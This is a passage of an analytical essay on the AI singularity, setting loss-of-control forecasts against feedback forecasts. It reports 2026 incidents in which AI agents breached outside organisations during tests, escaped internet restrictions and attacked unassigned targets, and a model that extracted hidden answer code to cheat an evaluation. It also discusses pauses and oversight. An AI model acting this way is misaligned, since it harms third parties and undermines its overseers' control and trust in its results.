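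Nobody had predicted this behaviour, and the test's designers had failed to steer it. They could still stop it, but only after a delay, because the power to stop an AI system is of little use until someone knows that it needs stopping. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible and then moved to contain them. OpenAI was still deciding weeks later which models to train, so the incident falls well short of a sudden loss of control. Anthropic took longer to disclose similar problems. On 30 July it said that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests that, according to the Anadolu Agency, went back to April.

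These incidents are a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the danger lies in deployment, since the harm took place while the companies were still testing. They could reply that a test with a path to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that ordinary precautions would have prevented the breaches. A later incident makes it harder to believe that such precautions are easy. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September, after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its controls, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

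Prediction improved somewhat when outsiders tested a model in advance. According to The Next Web, Britain's AI Security Institute ran an early version of OpenAI's Astra in a simulated network with some safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. A company can learn from such a figure that a model is likely to exceed its instructions, but not when it will do so or what it will attack.

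The pauses in training are the best evidence that people can still stop parts of the process. OpenAI announced in August that it had suspended one kind of training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted its external hacking tests. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped all other training and testing that involved tool use by its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a new model planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits testers had set.

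However, each company stopped only its own work. OpenAI began releasing Astra between its August and September pauses. Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September, as OpenAI's second pause was beginning, and Google announced another on 30 September. The companies had not promised to pause regardless of their rivals. Semafor reported that in February Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now halt only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Vinge and Dafoe described this competitive pressure.

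Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tried to address that problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. These responses show that rivals can agree on inspection fairly quickly, but coordinating the speed of development is much harder, and Anthropic could not do it alone.

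On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. These measures might help people steer AI development, because an auditor can find problems that a company has missed or is reluctant to discuss. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It gives no one the power to make a company stop, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. New York has gone further with a binding law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

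Much of this supports Jedlička's view. The incidents led to pauses, investigations and demands for regulation, which are the negative feedback he thinks the gradual scenarios neglect. But this is not yet a social singularity. The pauses were mostly a reaction to what AI systems had already done, just as the Swing Riots were a reaction to machines already in use. Amodei's essay and the accord fit the definition better because both deal with more powerful systems still to come, but by early October neither had visibly changed the pace of the industry as a whole.

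## What each reading implies for forecasting

Amodei's essay and the White House accord both dealt with AI systems that nobody had built yet, so both depended on forecasts. The two readings call for different kinds of forecast, because someone who expects an event wants to know when it will happen, while someone who expects a continuing process wants to know how fast it is going and whether people are keeping up.

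### A date or a rate

On the loss-of-control reading, a forecaster has four tasks.

1. Name a threshold, such as an AI system that can do AI research without people.
2. Estimate when some system will cross it.
3. List signs that the threshold is close.
4. Stop there, because minds beyond human prediction will decide what happens next.

Vinge roughly followed these steps in 1993. His threshold was superhuman intelligence, he gave dates for it, and his signs included machines taking over increasingly high-level work. Kurzweil ignores the fourth step. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he puts the singularity in the mid-2040s and then describes how intelligence will spread from Earth and fill the universe.

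A forecast needs a precise threshold. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and asked whether the model would "dramatically" accelerate the company's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Such questions have a yes-or-no answer only once someone decides how much acceleration is dramatic.

A forecaster who holds the feedback reading measures how fast tools are improving and how long people take to adapt to them, then repeats the measurements each year and revises the forecast. The forecast has no final date, and its errors should grow smoothly the further ahead it extends, because the model has no point beyond which prediction becomes impossible.

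Suppose two forecasters, one assuming exponential growth and the other hyperbolic growth, both expect technology to double in ten years, but it takes eleven. The table shows how far each forecast overshoots if its type of curve is correct.

| Years from start | Exponential forecast divided by the true level | Hyperbolic forecast divided by the true level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 15 | 1.10 | 1.27 |
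| 19 | 1.13 | 2.7 |
| 19.9 | 1.13 | 19 |

Both forecasts look accurate for fifteen years. After that, the exponential forecast keeps getting slightly worse, while the hyperbolic one becomes useless shortly before the date of its singularity. Hyperbolic growth can therefore produce something like a prediction horizon without any superhuman minds. Supporters of the feedback reading can expect errors to grow smoothly only if growth is not hyperbolic and has no sudden jumps, which Hanson thinks have happened twice.

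### Dated forecasts and their record

People predicted dates for the singularity before it had a name. In 1909, starting from the growth of coal mining, Henry Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That date, a year before von Foerster's, has passed.

Vinge made two forecasts in 1993. He wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. The first forecast fell due in 2023. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* judges it leniently, noting that the date passed only a few years ago and that AI may be close to improving itself without supervision. But nobody knew how to build a superhuman mind in 2023, so the forecast failed on the ordinary meaning of "means". Vinge's defenders could say that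 the means existed but nobody had recognised them, which would be very hard to disprove. The second forecast is better because it will clearly have failed if no superhuman intelligence has appeared by the end of 2030.

Kurzweil's dates also refer to two different events. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, and he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with AI. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, so intelligence would have to double roughly every six months between 2029 and 2045. If it doubled once a year, the increase would take until 2059. Kurzweil based his forecast on the growth of computing power, which people can measure, but nobody has a unit of intelligence for checking the billionfold increase.

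One form of the 2029 prediction is easier to test. In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, and they agreed on detailed rules for how judges would try to tell the computer from people in conversation. A program could pass that test without being able to do everything a person can. In 2010, Kurzweil rated his earlier predictions 86 per cent accurate, though some independent estimates are much lower. Even 86 per cent accuracy would be weak evidence for his 2045 date, because predictions about computer speeds and consumer gadgets are a poor test of someone's ability to date an unprecedented event.

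In 2024, Elon Musk predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across a wide range of tasks, by 2025, and then changed the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026). In January 2026, he told an audience at Davos that AI could surpass human intelligence "as early as 2026" (Umeh, 2026). That wording gives only the earliest possible date, so the forecast isn't much use for predicting when this will happen, and it can't be proved wrong when 2026 ends.

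More systematic forecasts come from three organisations. Metaculus is a website where people submit and update predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its latest dates. The AI Futures Project is best known for the scenario *AI 2027* (2025). In an April 2026 update, its researchers Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of tasks that AI systems can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The table compares these forecasts with the older ones.

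| Forecast | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Superhuman intelligence exists |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | An AI can do everything any person can do |
| Kurzweil | 2045 | People have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | End of 2027 | An AI is far better than the best people at every intellectual task |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | One system passes a Turing test, a language puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game quickly |
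| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and written tests of knowledge and programming, and assembles a model car from instructions |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Most of a panel agrees that AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |

It would be a mistake to average these dates. Kurzweil's 2029 event is harder than the one Metaculus forecasters expect in 2032, yet he expects it sooner, so their disagreement is larger than three years. Trouble with robot hands could delay the model car for a decade without affecting AI research or the Forecasting Research Institute's question, which excludes work that is mainly physical.

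The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the typical expert thinks is 80 per cent likely. Since 2050 is the middle date under that condition, these experts give AGI a 40 per cent chance of existing by 2050, so they think it probably won't exist by then. Superforecasters gave 2047 on the same condition. The institute warns that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

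The events in the table are all machine capabilities rather than losses of control, so a forecaster who wants to date the singularity in the loss-of-control sense also needs an argument that people will lose control soon after machines acquire those capabilities. Bostrom supplied such an argument, but the forecast should also include the probability that its conclusion is true. If AGI has an even chance of arriving by some date, and people have a one-in-three chance of losing control within a few years of its arrival, the chance of both is one in six.

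### What the rate measures record

METR tracks the progress of AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes 50 per cent of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and later measurements, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In January, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. A correction in March lowered the recent values by up to 20 per cent, and later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

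The measure has since begun to fail. METR could establish only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR's test tasks are too short to measure more. METR (2026) found in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Models can outgrow a set of tests because nobody has written harder ones, so these problems aren't necessarily a sign that the prediction horizon is near.

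Epoch AI's capability index has no such ceiling as long as Epoch keeps adding harder tests. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it started rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about 15 points a year. Between GPT-5 and Astra it rose by about 16 points a year. So the index sped up once and then rose at a steady pace, which looks more like a jump between two modes than like a hyperbola.

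Adoption by companies is slower. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures from the same Census Bureau question that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of large companies were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profits was unchanged at 37 per cent. Factories that had bought electric motors but kept the overhead shafts would have shown the same pattern.

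### A steep series and a slow one

The time horizon is a good example of a steep series, and the Census figures are a good example of a slow one. Extrapolating the time horizon gives dates, but they depend on which doubling time one picks and which task length one considers important. This table starts from 16 hours in March 2026.

| Doubling time | Tasks of one working month (167 hours) | Tasks of one working year (2,000 hours) |
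|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |

The same exercise gives very different results for the Census figures. If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by six percentage points a year, it will reach half in a little under five years and 90 per cent in about eleven. On an S-curve through the same two data points, it would reach half in between three and four years and 90 per cent in about nine.

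Supporters of the loss-of-control reading think the steep series matters because the people who build AI also use it. If AI can do a month of research on its own, a few companies can use it to build better AI, then use that to build the next version. The slow series is then no reason for reassurance, since an explosion in software does not depend on dentists and insurers adopting AI. Slow adoption may even make matters worse by leaving most institutions unprepared.

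Supporters of the feedback reading take the steep series to show how fast the tools are improving under tidy conditions, and the slow one to show how long people need to put them to use. They expect most of the benefit to follow the slow series, as it did with electricity. Slow adoption should eventually slow the tools' improvement too, because AI companies need revenue from customers to buy more chips.

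Each side can explain both series, so neither series can settle the dispute alone. It would help to know whether performance on tests carries over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that it mostly doesn't. Using data from OpenAI and Google on what their own staff do with AI, he finds that the tasks AI completes there are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. Between June and October, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicts. Naam thinks tests favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas most work is messier.

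His data could also understate progress because people choose the tasks, and they may give better AI systems vaguer and harder ones. The success rate at each task length would then rise slowly even if the systems had improved a great deal. To rule this out, a company would have to give old and new systems the same real tasks.

Another METR report points the other way. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes how METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. It warned that the underlying index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually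 slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this as evidence that events were several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam and Mowshowitz compared new data with the same scenario in the same month and reached opposite conclusions. Both could be right about their own data, because models might be improving faster on well-defined tasks while still doing poorly on messy ones.

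METR's finding also seems to conflict with the steady pace of Epoch's index. One likely reason is that METR included models Anthropic had not released, whereas the public index follows the best model from any company. Mowshowitz concedes that, on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and its pace otherwise stayed the same. The most informative measure of the pace of progress may therefore be one that outsiders can't reproduce.

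### Forecasts that change what people do

A forecast about technology may affect the people who build it. If they act on a warning and nothing bad happens, the warning may have been wrong or it may have prevented the harm. Before the year 2000, for example, engineers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail when the date changed. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Critics pointed out that little went wrong in Italy or South Korea either, although both had done less to prepare. This suggests that people had exaggerated the danger, at least in part.

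How much a failed warning should count against a pessimist depends on whether people acted on it. Suppose a pessimist gives a disaster a 60 per cent chance if people ignore the warning and 10 per cent if they act on it, while a sceptic gives it 5 per cent in both cases. The disaster doesn't happen. If people ignored the warning, the sceptic gave this outcome a 95 per cent chance and the pessimist 40 per cent, so it favours the sceptic by more than two to one. If people acted, the figures are 95 and 90 per cent, so the outcome barely favours the sceptic.

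This could excuse every failed forecast. To prevent that, forecasters can publish both probabilities in advance and state what would count as acting on the warning. They should also check that the warning caused the change in people's behaviour. Von Foerster gets little credit by this test, because families had fewer children for other reasons. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model in September is a clearer case, since the company was reacting to test results that predicted trouble, but the decision also means that nobody will find out what the model would have done in public use.

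Jedlička's social singularity is an extreme case of the same effect. Supporters of the feedback reading should handle it more easily, because they already treat people's reactions as part of the process. They revise their forecasts when those reactions change, while someone who has announced a date has to defend it or explain it away.

### Assumptions of inevitability

Forecasts can also speed up what they predict. Fisher and Severini argue that companies and governments that believe AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to race to build it, and that if it does become inevitable, this belief will be a large part of the cause.

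"Transformationalists" expect AI to transform society. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, and weak ones think it is likely. The forecast depends on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and people could recognise it, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether progress will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. A transformationalist needs favourable answers to all three, and a strong one has to be certain of each. If each answer had an 80 per cent chance of being favourable, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be about 51 per cent.

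These assumptions are hard to spot in some forecasts. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually flattens into an S-curve, but expects another to take over, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. This is hard to refute, because any slowdown might be the gap before the next technology. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on surveys of experts instead. But Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters themselves had run, and that only 31 per cent of those asked in the more recent survey replied. Many of the respondents may already have expected a singularity.

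Sceptics make similar assumptions. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, thinks that anything subject to competition has a natural limit and therefore follows an S-curve. In 2005, he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent of the population. In the United States the figure is now about 92 per cent. Modis offered the forecast as an illustration, but it shows that a curve with a ceiling can be as misleading as one without. Supporters of the feedback reading also assume that every tool will lead to another, but the cycle might run down, as Bisson thinks it has.

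Fisher and Severini go too far in presenting the whole debate as a philosophical one that evidence may never settle. Measurement can partly answer their third question, about the course of progress, and Modis's forecast failed when people checked it against the data. But evidence can't justify certainty about what will happen decades ahead, so the criticism weakens the case for strong transformationalism much more than for the weak version.

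### The claims of 2026

These problems all came up in 2026, when the heads of several AI companies announced that the singularity had begun or was about to begin. Axios' *The singularity is here, again* (2023) had reported an earlier round of excitement in Silicon Valley, but the 2026 announcements came from people with access to the most advanced systems.

In less than a month, Musk treated the singularity as past, future and just beginning. In early January he said that humanity had entered it, and LaPresse (2026) reported that he described it as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", where AI surpasses human intelligence. In his Davos forecast two weeks later, AI had yet to surpass human intelligence. By the start of February, when AI agents were chatting on a social network called Moltbook, Fortune (2026) quoted him as seeing "just the very early stages of the singularity".

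In May, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed a product launch by saying that humanity was at "the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". His view combines the two readings. La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis* reports that he expects very fast but incremental improvement, with no single day on which superintelligence arrives. It also reports that he considers it impossible to predict what the world will look like after AGI. But he proposed a definite test for AGI itself, which is to give an AI only what people knew in 1901 and see whether it can make the discoveries Einstein published in 1905.

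On 25 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." According to 新智元's report on the interview, *奥特曼马斯克豪言* (2026), he also described progress as gradual, said that scientists had become two to three times as productive, and thought that no single moment felt like a tipping point. But he called the present a decisive period, in which the curve could go one way or another.

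Journalists had to supply their own definitions of the singularity, and these differed. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) defined it as the point at which progress outruns people's ability to predict or control it. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) defined it as AI that surpasses humans. An AI company could build AI that improves itself years before progress outruns people's ability to predict or control it.

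In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that "none of them has actually defined what they mean". He tried several definitions and argued that AI met none of them, because people can still switch the systems off, have not merged with machines, and can still see some way into the future. To test AI against Good's definition, a machine that surpasses people at everything, he listed ten things a system as good as the best people should be able to do and found that current AI could manage at most two. He also pointed to employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired people.

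Marcus's argument about control is hasty. He described the Hugging Face attack as a drill because OpenAI had started the test with its usual safeguards off. That makes the attack weaker evidence of a runaway, but OpenAI still failed to steer the agents. The rehiring shows that AI is less useful than some employers thought, which has little to do with who controls it. Marcus also tested several meanings of the singularity but left out the feedback reading, which is closest to what Altman described.

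The dispute was still going in November. After an Anthropic researcher announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, Musk again declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, had already explained why such exchanges don't settle the question. They argue that intelligence has no single scale, so machines can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another. "Surpassing humans" is therefore a threshold only when the task is specified.

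### Scoring Altman's claim

On the loss-of-control reading, Altman's claim was almost certainly false in July. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, proposed that a singularity requires people to lose control of an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. The claim also fails under Thorstad's milder definition, which requires a break in history after which people's fate depends largely on how they interact with artificial agents.

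On the feedback reading, the claim was true but not very informative. AI was changing how researchers worked, and they were using it to build better AI. But people and technology had been changing each other for thousands of years, so "now" has to mean something more, such as that the process has clearly sped up. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled somewhat supports that version. The only measure Altman offered was scientists' productivity, and a two- to threefold rise is large but not unprecedented. Americans' output per hour rose by more than that over the twentieth century, though much more slowly.

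His claim is persuasive partly because it mixes the two. "This is the moment" suggests an event, while gradual progress without a tipping point suggests that nobody needs to worry about one. A forecaster would have to choose, because predicting an event requires a threshold and predicting gradual progress requires a rate.

Altman could reply that life still feels normal and has gone on improving smoothly, which is no evidence either way. Bostrom's comparison with a black hole, which The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes from an interview, explains why. Someone who falls across the event horizon can never return, yet at that point "everything still seems the same as before". Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, and thought that present AI cannot keep learning from experience.

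A boat above a waterfall illustrates the same point without the physics. If its engine can manage 10 kilometres an hour and the river speeds up steadily towards the edge, the boat can't get back once the current exceeds 10 kilometres an hour. The passengers feel nothing special as they pass that point, so a smooth ride isn't evidence that they can still get back. Similarly, people may stop being surprised by chatbots whether or not humans have lost control of the technology.

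People could test whether they can still control AI development in two ways. They could estimate how much further improvement each improvement in AI produces, though economists can so far do this only roughly. They could also try to pause or redirect development, as companies briefly did in 2026. Both tests give better evidence than anyone's impression of how normal life feels.

### What to watch

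Over the next few years, the two readings lead to different expectations about at least five things.

1. Whether the pace of AI research keeps rising. If machines are taking over the loop, a company whose progress has doubled should see it double again before long, even if its computing power grows no faster than before. If people remain necessary, the acceleration should level off as the work shifts to decisions and experiments that AI can't speed up.

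2. Whether the gap between tests and real work closes. On the loss-of-control reading it should shrink within a few generations of models, since a system able to run AI research would have to cope with unclear instructions and messy data. On the feedback reading it should shrink mainly where companies have reorganised their work, and at about the speed at which they do so.

3. What happens when people leave a research project. A company could run similar projects with and without human researchers and compare the results. The loss-of-control reading leads one to expect no difference by about the time *AI 2027* and similar forecasts fall due, whereas on the feedback reading people should keep finding new parts of the work where they make the results better.

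4. Where the economic gains appear. An explosion inside a few companies would show up first in their own research and revenue, perhaps while output elsewhere had hardly changed. The slower cycle should produce a broad rise in productivity some years after adoption, and the firms that reorganised first should lead it.

5. How attempts to stop turn out. If control is slipping towards a sudden loss, pauses should become harder to enforce, and at some point a system will keep running after its owner has tried to shut it down. If people are adapting, inspections and pauses should become more routine, as they did with aircraft after crashes. A third outcome is possible, in which everyone can still order a pause but fewer and fewer people can afford one, and that would fit gradual disempowerment better than either.
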